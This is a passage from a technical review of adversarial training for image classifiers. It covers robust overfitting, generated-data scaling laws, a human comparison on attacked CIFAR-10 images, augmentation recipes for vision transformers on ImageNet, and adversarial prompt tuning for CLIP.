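| 500,000 | 62.76 | 62.77 | −0.01 | 90.58 |
| 1 million | 63.35 | 63.50 | −0.15 | 90.89 |
| 5 million | 64.05 | 64.05 | 0.00 | 90.93 |
| 50 million | 64.53 | 64.51 | 0.02 | 91.15 |

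With 200,000 generated images, the drop was almost gone, but the best accuracy rose another 4.6 points as the number of images grew to 50 million. Removing most of the robust overfitting therefore took much less data than reaching the highest robustness.

Original CIFAR-10 images made up 30% of each batch, so the network trained on each one about 120 times in 400 epochs. Without generated images, robust accuracy peaked at epoch 91, after 91 passes over each image. Repeated exposure alone therefore doesn't cause the later decline, at least when most of the batch consists of other images.

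Wang and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 500,000 images and attributed this to the network's limited capacity. Short training may be another reason, because a network draws only 14 to 16 million generated images in 400 epochs, so most of a set of 50 million goes unused. Longer runs with a larger batch size support this explanation. The figures are again AutoAttack accuracies for a WRN-28-10.

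| Epochs | No generated images, best | No generated images, final | 20 million, best | 20 million, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54.57 | 44.89 | 63.69 | 63.84 |
| 800 | 53.13 | 44.58 | 65.66 | 65.63 |
| 1,600 | | | 67.14 | 67.10 |
| 2,400 | | | 67.31 | 67.30 |

Training for longer made the best checkpoint worse without generated images, but with them it added about 3.5 points and the best checkpoint came near the end, as in ordinary deep learning. Pang and colleagues had found a batch size of 128 to be best for CIFAR-10 alone, but with five million generated images, accuracy rose with every increase in batch size up to 2,048.

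The size of the robust generalization gap is less certain. Wang and colleagues reported a gap of nearly 60 points at the end of training without generated images. That must be too high, at least under the attack they used for testing, because the final network had 46.5% test accuracy under PGD with 40 steps, and even perfect training accuracy would leave a gap of only 53.5 points. As they added generated images, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose. The gap therefore shrank partly because the network fitted its training images less closely, as it does with a strong penalty, but here test robustness improved too.

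The largest network, a WRN-70-16 trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images, had 70.69% AutoAttack accuracy and 93.25% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the same method reached 42.67% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 34.64% for the best earlier model trained without extra collected images.

### Augmentation after generated data

Wang and colleagues also tested five augmentations with one million generated images, and none improved on cropping and flipping. They say this contradicts earlier research. The table compares the gains in AutoAttack accuracy, in percentage points, with those that Li and Spratling measured without added images. Both experiments used averaged weights.

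| Augmentation | Gain without added images (PreAct ResNet-18) | Gain with 1 million generated images (WRN-28-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Cutout | +1.00 | −0.05 |
| CutMix | +1.39 | −0.54 |
| AutoAugment | +0.35 | −0.49 |
| IDBH | +2.31 | −0.11 |

The standard deviation across five runs with cropping and flipping was 0.12 points, so cutout and IDBH had no detectable effect, while CutMix and AutoAugment probably did some harm. The difference in architecture is unlikely to explain why the gains disappeared, because larger networks usually benefit more from augmentation.

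There is little real contradiction here. Augmentation helps adversarial training largely by limiting overfitting, and with a million generated images, overfitting no longer caused a drop that augmentation could prevent. Augmentation then had only the harmful effect of training the model on images unlike those in the test set.

The results conflict with those of Gowal and colleagues, who found CutMix compatible with generated images. Wang and colleagues suspect that CutMix's effect depends on the implementation. Every network in their comparison still used cropping and flipping or something similar, so their results don't show that augmentation is useless when data is plentiful.

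### A technique or new information

Images from a generator trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set are in one sense a form of augmentation, because everything in them comes from the original images, random noise and the design of the generator. Photographs from the web, by contrast, contain information that the training set doesn't.

The Gaussian model gives a reason to expect little help from generated images. Suppose a learner estimates θ from its training examples and then generates a billion new examples around that estimate. Their average is the same estimate, so the learner has gained nothing. A billion real unlabelled examples, however, would bring the estimate close to θ.

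Generated images nevertheless raised the best robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 from about 54% to 67%. The 50,000 original images and the assumptions built into a diffusion model must therefore have contained enough information to reach at least 67%, but ordinary adversarial training failed to extract it. This weakens the argument that robust accuracy is low simply because CIFAR-10 is too small, but it doesn't contradict the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues, which applies to a learner with no prior knowledge of θ. A diffusion model's architecture favours images with realistic local structure, and a classifier may lack this kind of prior knowledge.

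Outside data still helps. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy was 21.56% without generated images and 23.40% with images from an EDM trained only on Tiny ImageNet. Using an EDM trained on the full ImageNet raised it to 31.30%. About four-fifths of the total gain came with the ImageNet-trained EDM, although Wang and colleagues also used a larger share of generated images in that run.

Whether comparisons should allow generated images is a matter of convention. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes excluding all additional data as the usual fairness assumption in adversarial training. RobustBench doesn't count generated CIFAR-10 images as extra data, but it notes their use beside the entry. The distinction between generated and collected images matters to someone who wants a robust classifier only if collected images are unavailable. However, comparing a network trained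 on 50 million generated images with one trained on none is useless for judging whether a new loss function works.

Generating images also takes a lot of compute. At 20 denoising steps each, 50 million images require a billion steps. The longer training that these images make worthwhile is even harder to justify. The best WRN-28-10 trained for 2,400 epochs, about 26 times as long as the baseline needed to reach its peak. At equal training length, the gain is still about nine or ten points, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on very long runs. Wang and colleagues call the need for millions of generated images on such a small dataset inefficient.

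### Scaling laws

Larger networks, more images and better generators all helped, but these experiments didn't show how much of each to use. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) worked this out by training Wide ResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images. They varied image quality by changing the generator and its number of steps, and measured it by FID, a distance between the distributions of generated and real images that is zero if the two match.

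For N parameters, D training images and perfect image quality, the TRADES loss on attacked test images fitted the formula

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

More parameters reduce the first term and more images reduce the second, but neither affects the 0.48. Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. For images with an FID of F, the constant becomes 0.48(1 + F)^0.16, so poorer images raise the level at which the loss stops falling. The 9.89 becomes 9.89(1 + F)^(−0.28), so adding images also reduces the loss less when they are poor.

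Their best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, from generators with an FID of about 1.7. The formula gives

$$L \approx 0.06 + 0.07 + 0.56 \approx 0.70$$

The linear fit used to convert loss L to accuracy, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496L, gives about 74% here, and the measured AutoAttack accuracy was 73.71%. Four-fifths of the loss is the constant term, which extra training cannot remove.

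The same formula predicts that 100 times the compute, divided well between parameters and images, would raise accuracy by about four points, to 78%. Perfect images would raise it by about the same amount without more compute. With unlimited compute, accuracy would level off at about 84% with current generators and about 90% with perfect images.

Bartoldson and colleagues also used the formula to divide a fixed amount of compute between N and D. Training takes about 7,822ND arithmetic operations, and the lowest loss comes from increasing N and D at almost the same rate. By this standard, the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues was too large for the number of images it saw. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more images with the same compute, reached 71.59% AutoAttack accuracy, 0.9 points higher than the WRN-70-16.

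The long-range predictions deserve less confidence than the advice on model size. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. That is some 700 million times the compute of their best run, so the estimate is a huge extrapolation. The predicted plateau also depends on the chosen formula. Another formula they fitted has a constant of 0.52 for perfect images, which corresponds to a plateau of 87%. They fitted both formulas to results from Wide ResNets trained with TRADES, and a better architecture or training method could change all the constants.

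### The human comparison

A plateau below 100% could be a flaw in the formula, or some attacked images might be impossible to classify. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack and had three team members and GPT-4 classify the attacked versions. The three people then labelled the clean versions.

On average, the people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, 25% lower than their accuracy on the clean ones. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

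Bartoldson and colleagues argue that many of these images have become invalid, because the attack has removed the object or turned it into something else. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. For 39% of those, most labellers made the same mistake as the network. In one example, an attacked image of a horse looks like a dog. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

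This is good evidence that a budget of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images, and that 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target. The figure of 90% is much less certain. The study had only three human participants, all from the research team. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the clean versions, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. The attack targeted the network rather than the people, so attacking a different network would spoil different images. Earlier research cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks on more robust networks fool people more often. The close agreement between the human estimate and the plateau may therefore be partly a coincidence.

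The training attack can also produce invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that ten steps of PGD turned into something between a horse and a dog. This supports Dong, Xu and colleagues' argument that a label can be right for a clean image and wrong for its attacked version. A network can reach 100% robust accuracy on such training images only by memorizing them, so part of the robust generalization gap may come from images whose labels a good classifier should not predict.

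### The best results on CIFAR-10

RobustBench ranks the WRN-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues first at a perturbation budget of 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, still lists it first, two years after the model was published, and lists the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues fifth. The table groups leading and representative models by the images added to the CIFAR-10 training set, with accuracies in per cent.

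| Added images | Model | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-70-16 with CutMix, Rebuffi and colleagues | 87.25 | 60.07 |
| 500,000 collected | WRN-28-10, Carmon and colleagues | 89.7 | 59.53 |
| Collected | WRN-70-16, top such entry in early 2023 | 92.23 | 66.58 |
| 50 million generated | WRN-70-16, Wang and colleagues | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 300 million generated | WRN-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68 | 73.71 |
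| 300 million generated | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60 | 75.28 |

(Rebuffi and colleagues' figure comes from a close substitute for AutoAttack.)

MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after training, has the highest AutoAttack score but ranks second. This is because an attack adapted to it lowered its robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the same network without MeanSparse. AutoAttack is a strict test for ordinary networks, but it can overestimate the robustness of a defence that interferes with gradients.

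In this table, models trained with added generated images now lead those trained with added collected images by about seven points, though they also used far more images and trained for longer. The best model trained without added images scores more than 13 points below the leader.

RobustBench doesn't list training accuracy, so we can't tell from its rankings how much of the robust generalization gap remains, but another run by Bartoldson and colleagues gives some indication. They trained a network entirely on 300 million generated images and showed it each image only once, so it couldn't memorize images through repetition. It reached 71.7% AutoAttack accuracy, only two points below the leader. Its 28% error must come mainly from causes other than memorization, such as the network's limited size, differences between generated and real images, and test images that the attack has made invalid.

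## Large datasets, transformers and vision-language models

Nearly all the results so far come from convolutional networks and images of 32 × 32 pixels. ImageNet experiments typically use images of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 49 times as many colour values, and about 1.28 million training images instead of 50,000. Attacking every image at that scale takes a great deal of compute. *Generalist++* (2025) gives this as the reason adversarial training remains limited on large datasets, and uses three PGD steps instead of ten in its ImageNet experiments. Researchers have therefore run fewer controlled comparisons on ImageNet, often with only one or two attack steps and a perturbation budget of 4/255.

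Many of the newer networks are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels each, convert each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and combine information from all the tokens through an operation called attention. Convolutional layers are designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Transformers have weaker built-in assumptions, so they need more data or heavier augmentation to do well in ordinary training. Researchers disagree about whether they also need heavier augmentation in adversarial training.

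### The case for light augmentation

The standard recipe for training vision transformers combines a weight decay of 0.05 with mixup, CutMix, RandAugment and Random Erasing, which blanks out a random rectangle of the image. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) found that this recipe gives poor robustness to attack. An XCiT-S12 transformer trained this way reached only 28.70% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. A ResNet-50 of about the same size had reached 35.51% in earlier work, even though XCiT-S12 is the better classifier after ordinary training.

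To find the cause, they trained a much smaller XCiT on 100 of the ImageNet classes, with every combination of the four augmentations. All runs kept cropping, flipping and small colour changes. Under the first attack in AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 39.22% with these basic changes alone, 38.56% with mixup added, 37.64% with RandAugment added and 35.38% with all four augmentations added. Clean accuracy fell from 66.78% to 56.64% with all four. The test set has only 5,000 images, so the small loss with mixup could be chance, but the full combination clearly hurt accuracy.

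They then tried seven weight decay coefficients with light augmentation. A coefficient of 0.5, ten times the standard value, gave the best robust accuracy, 42.02%, while the other six gave between 38.66% and 40.88%. This decay is similar in strength to the 5·10⁻⁴ common on CIFAR-10 because the optimizers apply the coefficient differently. AdamW, the optimizer used here, shrinks the weights by 0.025% per step at a learning rate of 0.0005, and the usual CIFAR-10 settings with momentum shrink them by roughly 0.05%.

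The next table gives XCiT-S12's accuracies on the full ImageNet, in per cent, as Debenedetti and colleagues added the changes one at a time. Each row includes the changes above it.

| Training recipe | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.68 | 28.70 |
| Budget raised gradually over the first 10 epochs | 71.98 | 29.36 |
| Light augmentation | 71.70 | 38.78 |
| Weight decay of 0.5 | 72.34 | 41.78 |

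Light augmentation accounts for most of the improvement. The study also compared the standard and light recipes, with and without adversarial training, on other networks: DeiT-S (a plain vision transformer), ConvNeXt-T (a modern convolutional network) and PoolFormer-M12 (which replaces attention with simple averaging).

| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary training: standard recipe | Light recipe | AutoAttack accuracy, adversarial training: standard recipe | Light recipe |
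|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 80.53 | 78.96 | 28.70 | 41.78 |
| DeiT-S | 74.61 | 73.38 | 32.70 | 37.90 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 79.87 | 77.70 | 0.08 | 44.44 |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 76.84 | 75.74 | 34.08 | 34.72 |

The light recipe lowered clean accuracy by one to two points in ordinary training but raised robust accuracy in adversarial training on all four networks. Adversarial training of ConvNeXt-T collapsed with the standard recipe. PoolFormer-M12 kept a weight decay of 0.05 in adversarial training because 0.5 made it collapse, which may be why it gained so little. A recipe tuned for ordinary generalization can therefore be a poor starting point for robust generalization, even on a large dataset.

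### Heavy augmentation after clean pre-training

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, came to a different conclusion about augmentation. They found that heavy augmentation worked from the first epoch when adversarial training started from a network already trained normally on ImageNet. Their heavy setting used the same four augmentations as the standard recipe, plus label smoothing and weight averaging.

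The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in per cent at a budget of 4/255. Each column adds one change to the column before it, and the first three columns use 50 epochs of adversarial training. A convolutional stem uses a few small convolutions in place of the step that cuts the image into patches. Isotropic ConvNeXt processes patches as a transformer does, but with convolutions instead of attention.

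| Network | Random start, light augmentation | Clean pre-training | Heavy augmentation | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1 | 41.6 | 46.5 | 48.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6 | 42.2 | 47.5 | 49.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7 | 38.9 | 38.5 | 44.2 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 33.5 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 45.9 |
| ViT-S | 31.8 | 39.1 | 39.2 | 44.0 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4 | 44.3 | 44.0 | 48.1 |

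Clean pre-training improved every network by 4.5 to 9.9 points. Heavy augmentation added about five points to both versions of ConvNeXt-T but changed the other four networks, including the vision transformer, by less than half a point in 50 epochs.

Singh and colleagues saw little or no effect from weight averaging, and none from varying weight decay or label smoothing around their default values. By contrast, weight averaging and weight decay had both mattered a good deal on CIFAR-10.

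The gains from augmentation also depended on the attack. For the ordinary ConvNeXt-T, heavy augmentation raised accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack used in training but lowered it from 42.4% to 38.1% under an ℓ2 attack the network had not trained on. With a convolutional stem, accuracy under the ℓ2 attack rose from 42.4% to 47.8%.

### Why the recipes disagree

The two studies agree where their experiments overlap. In both, adversarial training of ConvNeXt-T fails if it starts from random weights with heavy augmentation. For the plain vision transformer (DeiT-S in one study, ViT-S in the other), the standard recipe did harm when training started from random weights, and heavy augmentation made no difference after clean pre-training. The starting weights therefore explain much of the disagreement. A pre-trained network already recognizes the objects, so it has less to learn at once when the images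 are both heavily augmented and adversarially perturbed.

The paper doesn't explain why ConvNeXt-T gained from heavy augmentation and the transformer did not. The two networks have similar numbers of weights, so size alone can't be the reason. Size may still matter over a wider range, since other researchers had trained a larger transformer, ViT-B, with heavy augmentation for 300 epochs and got the most robust ImageNet model of its time.

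The number of attack steps is another difference. Debenedetti and colleagues mostly trained with a single-step attack, while Singh and colleagues used two steps of an adaptive version of PGD. To see whether a short attack was strong enough, Debenedetti and colleagues compared the loss it produced with the loss after 200 steps of PGD:

$$d_k = \frac{L(x+\delta_k) - L(x+\delta_{200})}{L(x+\delta_{200})}$$

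A value near zero means that k steps reach almost the same loss as 200. For example, if the loss is 1.5 after one step and 2.0 after 200, d₁ is −0.25. With heavy augmentation, short attacks on XCiT-S12 fell much further below the 200-step attack than with the light recipe, so the network was training on weak attacks.

The full ImageNet results fit this explanation. Switching XCiT-S12 to light augmentation raised robust accuracy by 9.4 points but barely changed clean accuracy. If heavy augmentation had simply made the images too hard to learn, clean accuracy should have suffered too, as it did for the much smaller network on 100 classes. A second attack step might therefore have reduced the harm from heavy augmentation. When Debenedetti and colleagues trained the largest XCiT with two steps instead of one, its AutoAttack accuracy rose from 43.78% to 47.60%.

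The choice of baseline may also exaggerate the benefit of heavy augmentation. Trained from random initialization, ConvNeXt-T reached 44.44% after 110 epochs with the light recipe of Debenedetti and colleagues, but only 37.1% after 50 epochs with the light setting of Singh and colleagues. The first recipe also raised the perturbation budget gradually and used strong weight decay. Its result is about two points below the 46.5% that Singh and colleagues got with pre-training and heavy augmentation. Strong weight decay and heavy augmentation may partly substitute for each other, which would also explain why weight decay mattered in one study and not in the other. A fairer test would compare light and heavy augmentation from both random and pre-trained weights, with the best weight decay for each combination and the same number of epochs.

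These experiments provide little evidence about stochastic depth, which skips random blocks of layers. The 32 networks in Debenedetti and colleagues' ablation study differed in architecture, the gradual increase in budget, augmentation and weight decay, but not in stochastic depth.

Tuning augmentation separately for every network would avoid some of these problems but takes a lot of compute. Li, Qiu and Spratling (2023), in *AROID*, propose learning the augmentation during training instead. A second network chooses transformations for each image, and it learns to maximize

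$$\big[L_{\text{target}}(\hat x + \delta) - L_{\text{target}}(\hat x)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\big[L_{\text{clean}}(\hat x) - L_{\text{clean}}(x)\big]$$

Here x̂ is the augmented image. The first bracket measures how much an attack raises the loss of the network being trained, so it favours augmentations that leave the network vulnerable. The second measures how much the augmentation raises the loss of a fixed network trained on unaltered images, so it discourages augmentations that change the image too much. A further term keeps the choices varied. Li and colleagues report that the search took 9 GPU hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 412 for IDBH, and gave better robustness than other augmentation methods. The coefficient λ, which sets the hardness, still needs tuning.

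### Longer training, pre-training and web-scale data

When Singh and colleagues extended adversarial training from 50 to 300 epochs, robust accuracy rose on all six networks, by 2.0 to 5.7 points. On CIFAR-10 without added images, Wang and colleagues had found that doubling the length of training lowered the best accuracy. Heavy augmentation probably contributed to the difference, but we can't tell how much without a 300-epoch run using light augmentation. A large dataset alone isn't enough to prevent a decline, since robust error on ImageNet rose sharply when Rice and colleagues continued training a released ResNet-50.

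Transformers depend heavily on large datasets. When Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-S12 from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs, it reached 39.49% AutoAttack accuracy, well below the roughly 48% of an early-stopped ResNet-18. Adding generated images raised this to 47.88%. Adversarial pre-training on ImageNet followed by only 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 raised it to 56.14%, and clean accuracy rose from 82.84% to 90.06%. Pre-training therefore made up for much of the transformer's weakness when trained on CIFAR-10 alone, although it also counts as extra data.

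Web-scale collections could reduce repetition much further. One pass through a billion images involves as many training examples as about 780 epochs on ImageNet, but the network would have little opportunity to memorize images it sees only once. Theories based on memorization therefore predict almost no late decline. The closest direct evidence is Bartoldson and colleagues' single-pass CIFAR-10 run, which came within two points of their best model.

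Encoders from AdvXL, a project in web-scale adversarial training, now appear in multimodal language models. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares them with several other robust image encoders. Such comparisons measure how well finished systems resist attacks, but they can't show whether overfitting occurred during training. The encoders also differ in size, training method and data, so a higher score wouldn't isolate the effect of training on each image only once.

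### Adversarial prompt tuning

A vision-language model such as CLIP learns from images paired with captions. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which convert images and text into vectors that it can compare. To classify a photograph, one writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. If z(x) is the image vector and t_c the text vector for class c, the predicted probability is

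$$p(c\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(z(x),t_c)/T\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(z(x),t_k)/T\big)}$$

where the constant T controls how confident the predictions are. The model can classify images into classes it was never specifically trained on, because a new class needs only a name.

Adversarial prompt tuning keeps both encoders fixed and replaces the words "a photo of a" with a short sequence of learned vectors. Training still uses images attacked with PGD but updates only those vectors, which takes far less compute than training the encoders. *Learning What Not to Learn* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used 16 vectors, or about 8,000 numbers, with a CLIP model that had already undergone adversarial fine-tuning.

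They divided the classes in each of 11 datasets into base classes, used for training, and new classes, used only for testing. In a run on Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, the robust loss on base classes fell or stayed level on both training and test images. On new classes, the robust test loss rose steadily during training. The gap between robust and clean loss also widened on new classes but not on base classes.

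Chen and colleagues call this "robust generalization overfitting", which differs from the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues described. The robust generalization gap measures only failures on new images of known classes, such as when a prompt trained on cats and dogs fails on an attacked photograph of another cat. It doesn't measure failures on new classes, such as horses. More photographs of cats and dogs might therefore reduce the gap without making the prompt any more robust on horses.

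The lack of overfitting on base classes makes sense, because the prompt's 8,000 trainable parameters leave little room to memorize individual images. The prompt can still suit one set of class names better than another. The usual form of early stopping does not detect this kind of overfitting, since performance on validation images from the base classes would not decline. Choosing a checkpoint would require validation classes that were not used to train the prompt.

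To test whether the training settings caused the problem, Chen and colleagues varied the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.004 and the length of training from 50 to 200 epochs. A gap in robust loss between base and new classes appeared throughout, though its size varied, so neither shorter training nor a lower learning rate within these ranges removed it.

The table shows average accuracies in per cent over the 11 datasets, with 16 training images per base class and a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255. ADAPT is the paper's proposed remedy, and FAP is an earlier method that learns prompts for both the image and text encoders.

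| Prompt | Base, clean | Base, robust | New, clean | New, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 44.51 | 14.62 | 42.16 | 16.14 |
| Tuned text prompt | 58.62 | 27.40 | 30.13 | 10.96 |
| ADAPT, text prompt | 60.04 | 27.48 | 38.98 | 15.65 |
| FAP, image and text prompts | 58.00 | 27.96 | 39.77 | 16.17 |
| ADAPT, image and text prompts | 56.82 | 28.52 | 41.39 | 17.76 |

Ordinary adversarial prompt tuning nearly doubled robust accuracy on base classes but lowered it by about a third on new classes, where it fell on nine of the 11 datasets. A larger CLIP model showed the same pattern, and its average robustness on new classes fell from 40.04% to 32.47% over ten datasets.

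Clean accuracy on new classes also fell by more than a quarter, so much of the damage seems to come from the learned prompt failing to transfer to new class names, even without attacks. The widening difference between robust and clean loss suggests that attacks add to the damage.

### Shortcuts and the hand-written prompt

Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to shortcuts, features that help resist attacks on the base classes but don't carry over to others. They illustrate this with two artificial features, one meaningful and one a shortcut. The base classes are twice as far apart along the shortcut, so adversarial training relies mainly on it. The new classes reverse the shortcut, and robust accuracy on them falls to zero. Since the reversal was part of the design, the result shows only that shortcuts could cause such a failure.

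An experiment on real CLIP features gives some evidence that certain features transfer to new classes better than others. On DTD, a dataset of textures, a projection learned through adversarial training on the base classes split each image vector into two parts. The part useful for base classes had 15.74% robust accuracy on them and 10.65% on new classes. The remainder had 9.78% on base classes and 14.98% on new ones. This test covers only one dataset.

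ADAPT trains additional "decoy" prompts to pick up shortcuts and penalizes the main prompt for pointing in the same direction as a decoy. It also penalizes the main prompt for moving away from the hand-written one:

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + \beta\,\|t - t_{\text{hand}}\|_1 + \lambda\cos^2(\bar t,\, \bar t_{\text{decoy}})$$

Here t contains the text vectors for all classes, and a bar marks their average. The middle term resembles weight decay, except that it pulls the text vectors towards those of the hand-written prompt instead of pulling weights towards zero. Removing this term caused the largest drop in robust accuracy on new classes, from 15.65% to 12.54%. Removing the penalty for similarity to the decoys lowered that accuracy to 13.16%. A fairly conventional regularizer therefore matters at least as much as the decoys.

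Chen and colleagues also prove that the tuned prompt correctly classifies attacked images from new classes, regardless of their shortcut features, if it stays close enough to the hand-written prompt and relies little on shortcuts. The proof assumes that the hand-written prompt already classifies these images correctly by a sufficient margin. It therefore guarantees that tuning preserves some existing robustness, but not that it adds any.

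In the same comparison, the gains on new classes are modest. Averaged over ten datasets, robust accuracy on new classes under AutoAttack was 13.18% with the hand-written prompt, 8.56% after ordinary tuning, 12.59% with the text version of ADAPT and 13.79% with the version that also tunes image prompts. The best method recovered the robustness lost in ordinary tuning and added about 0.6 percentage points.
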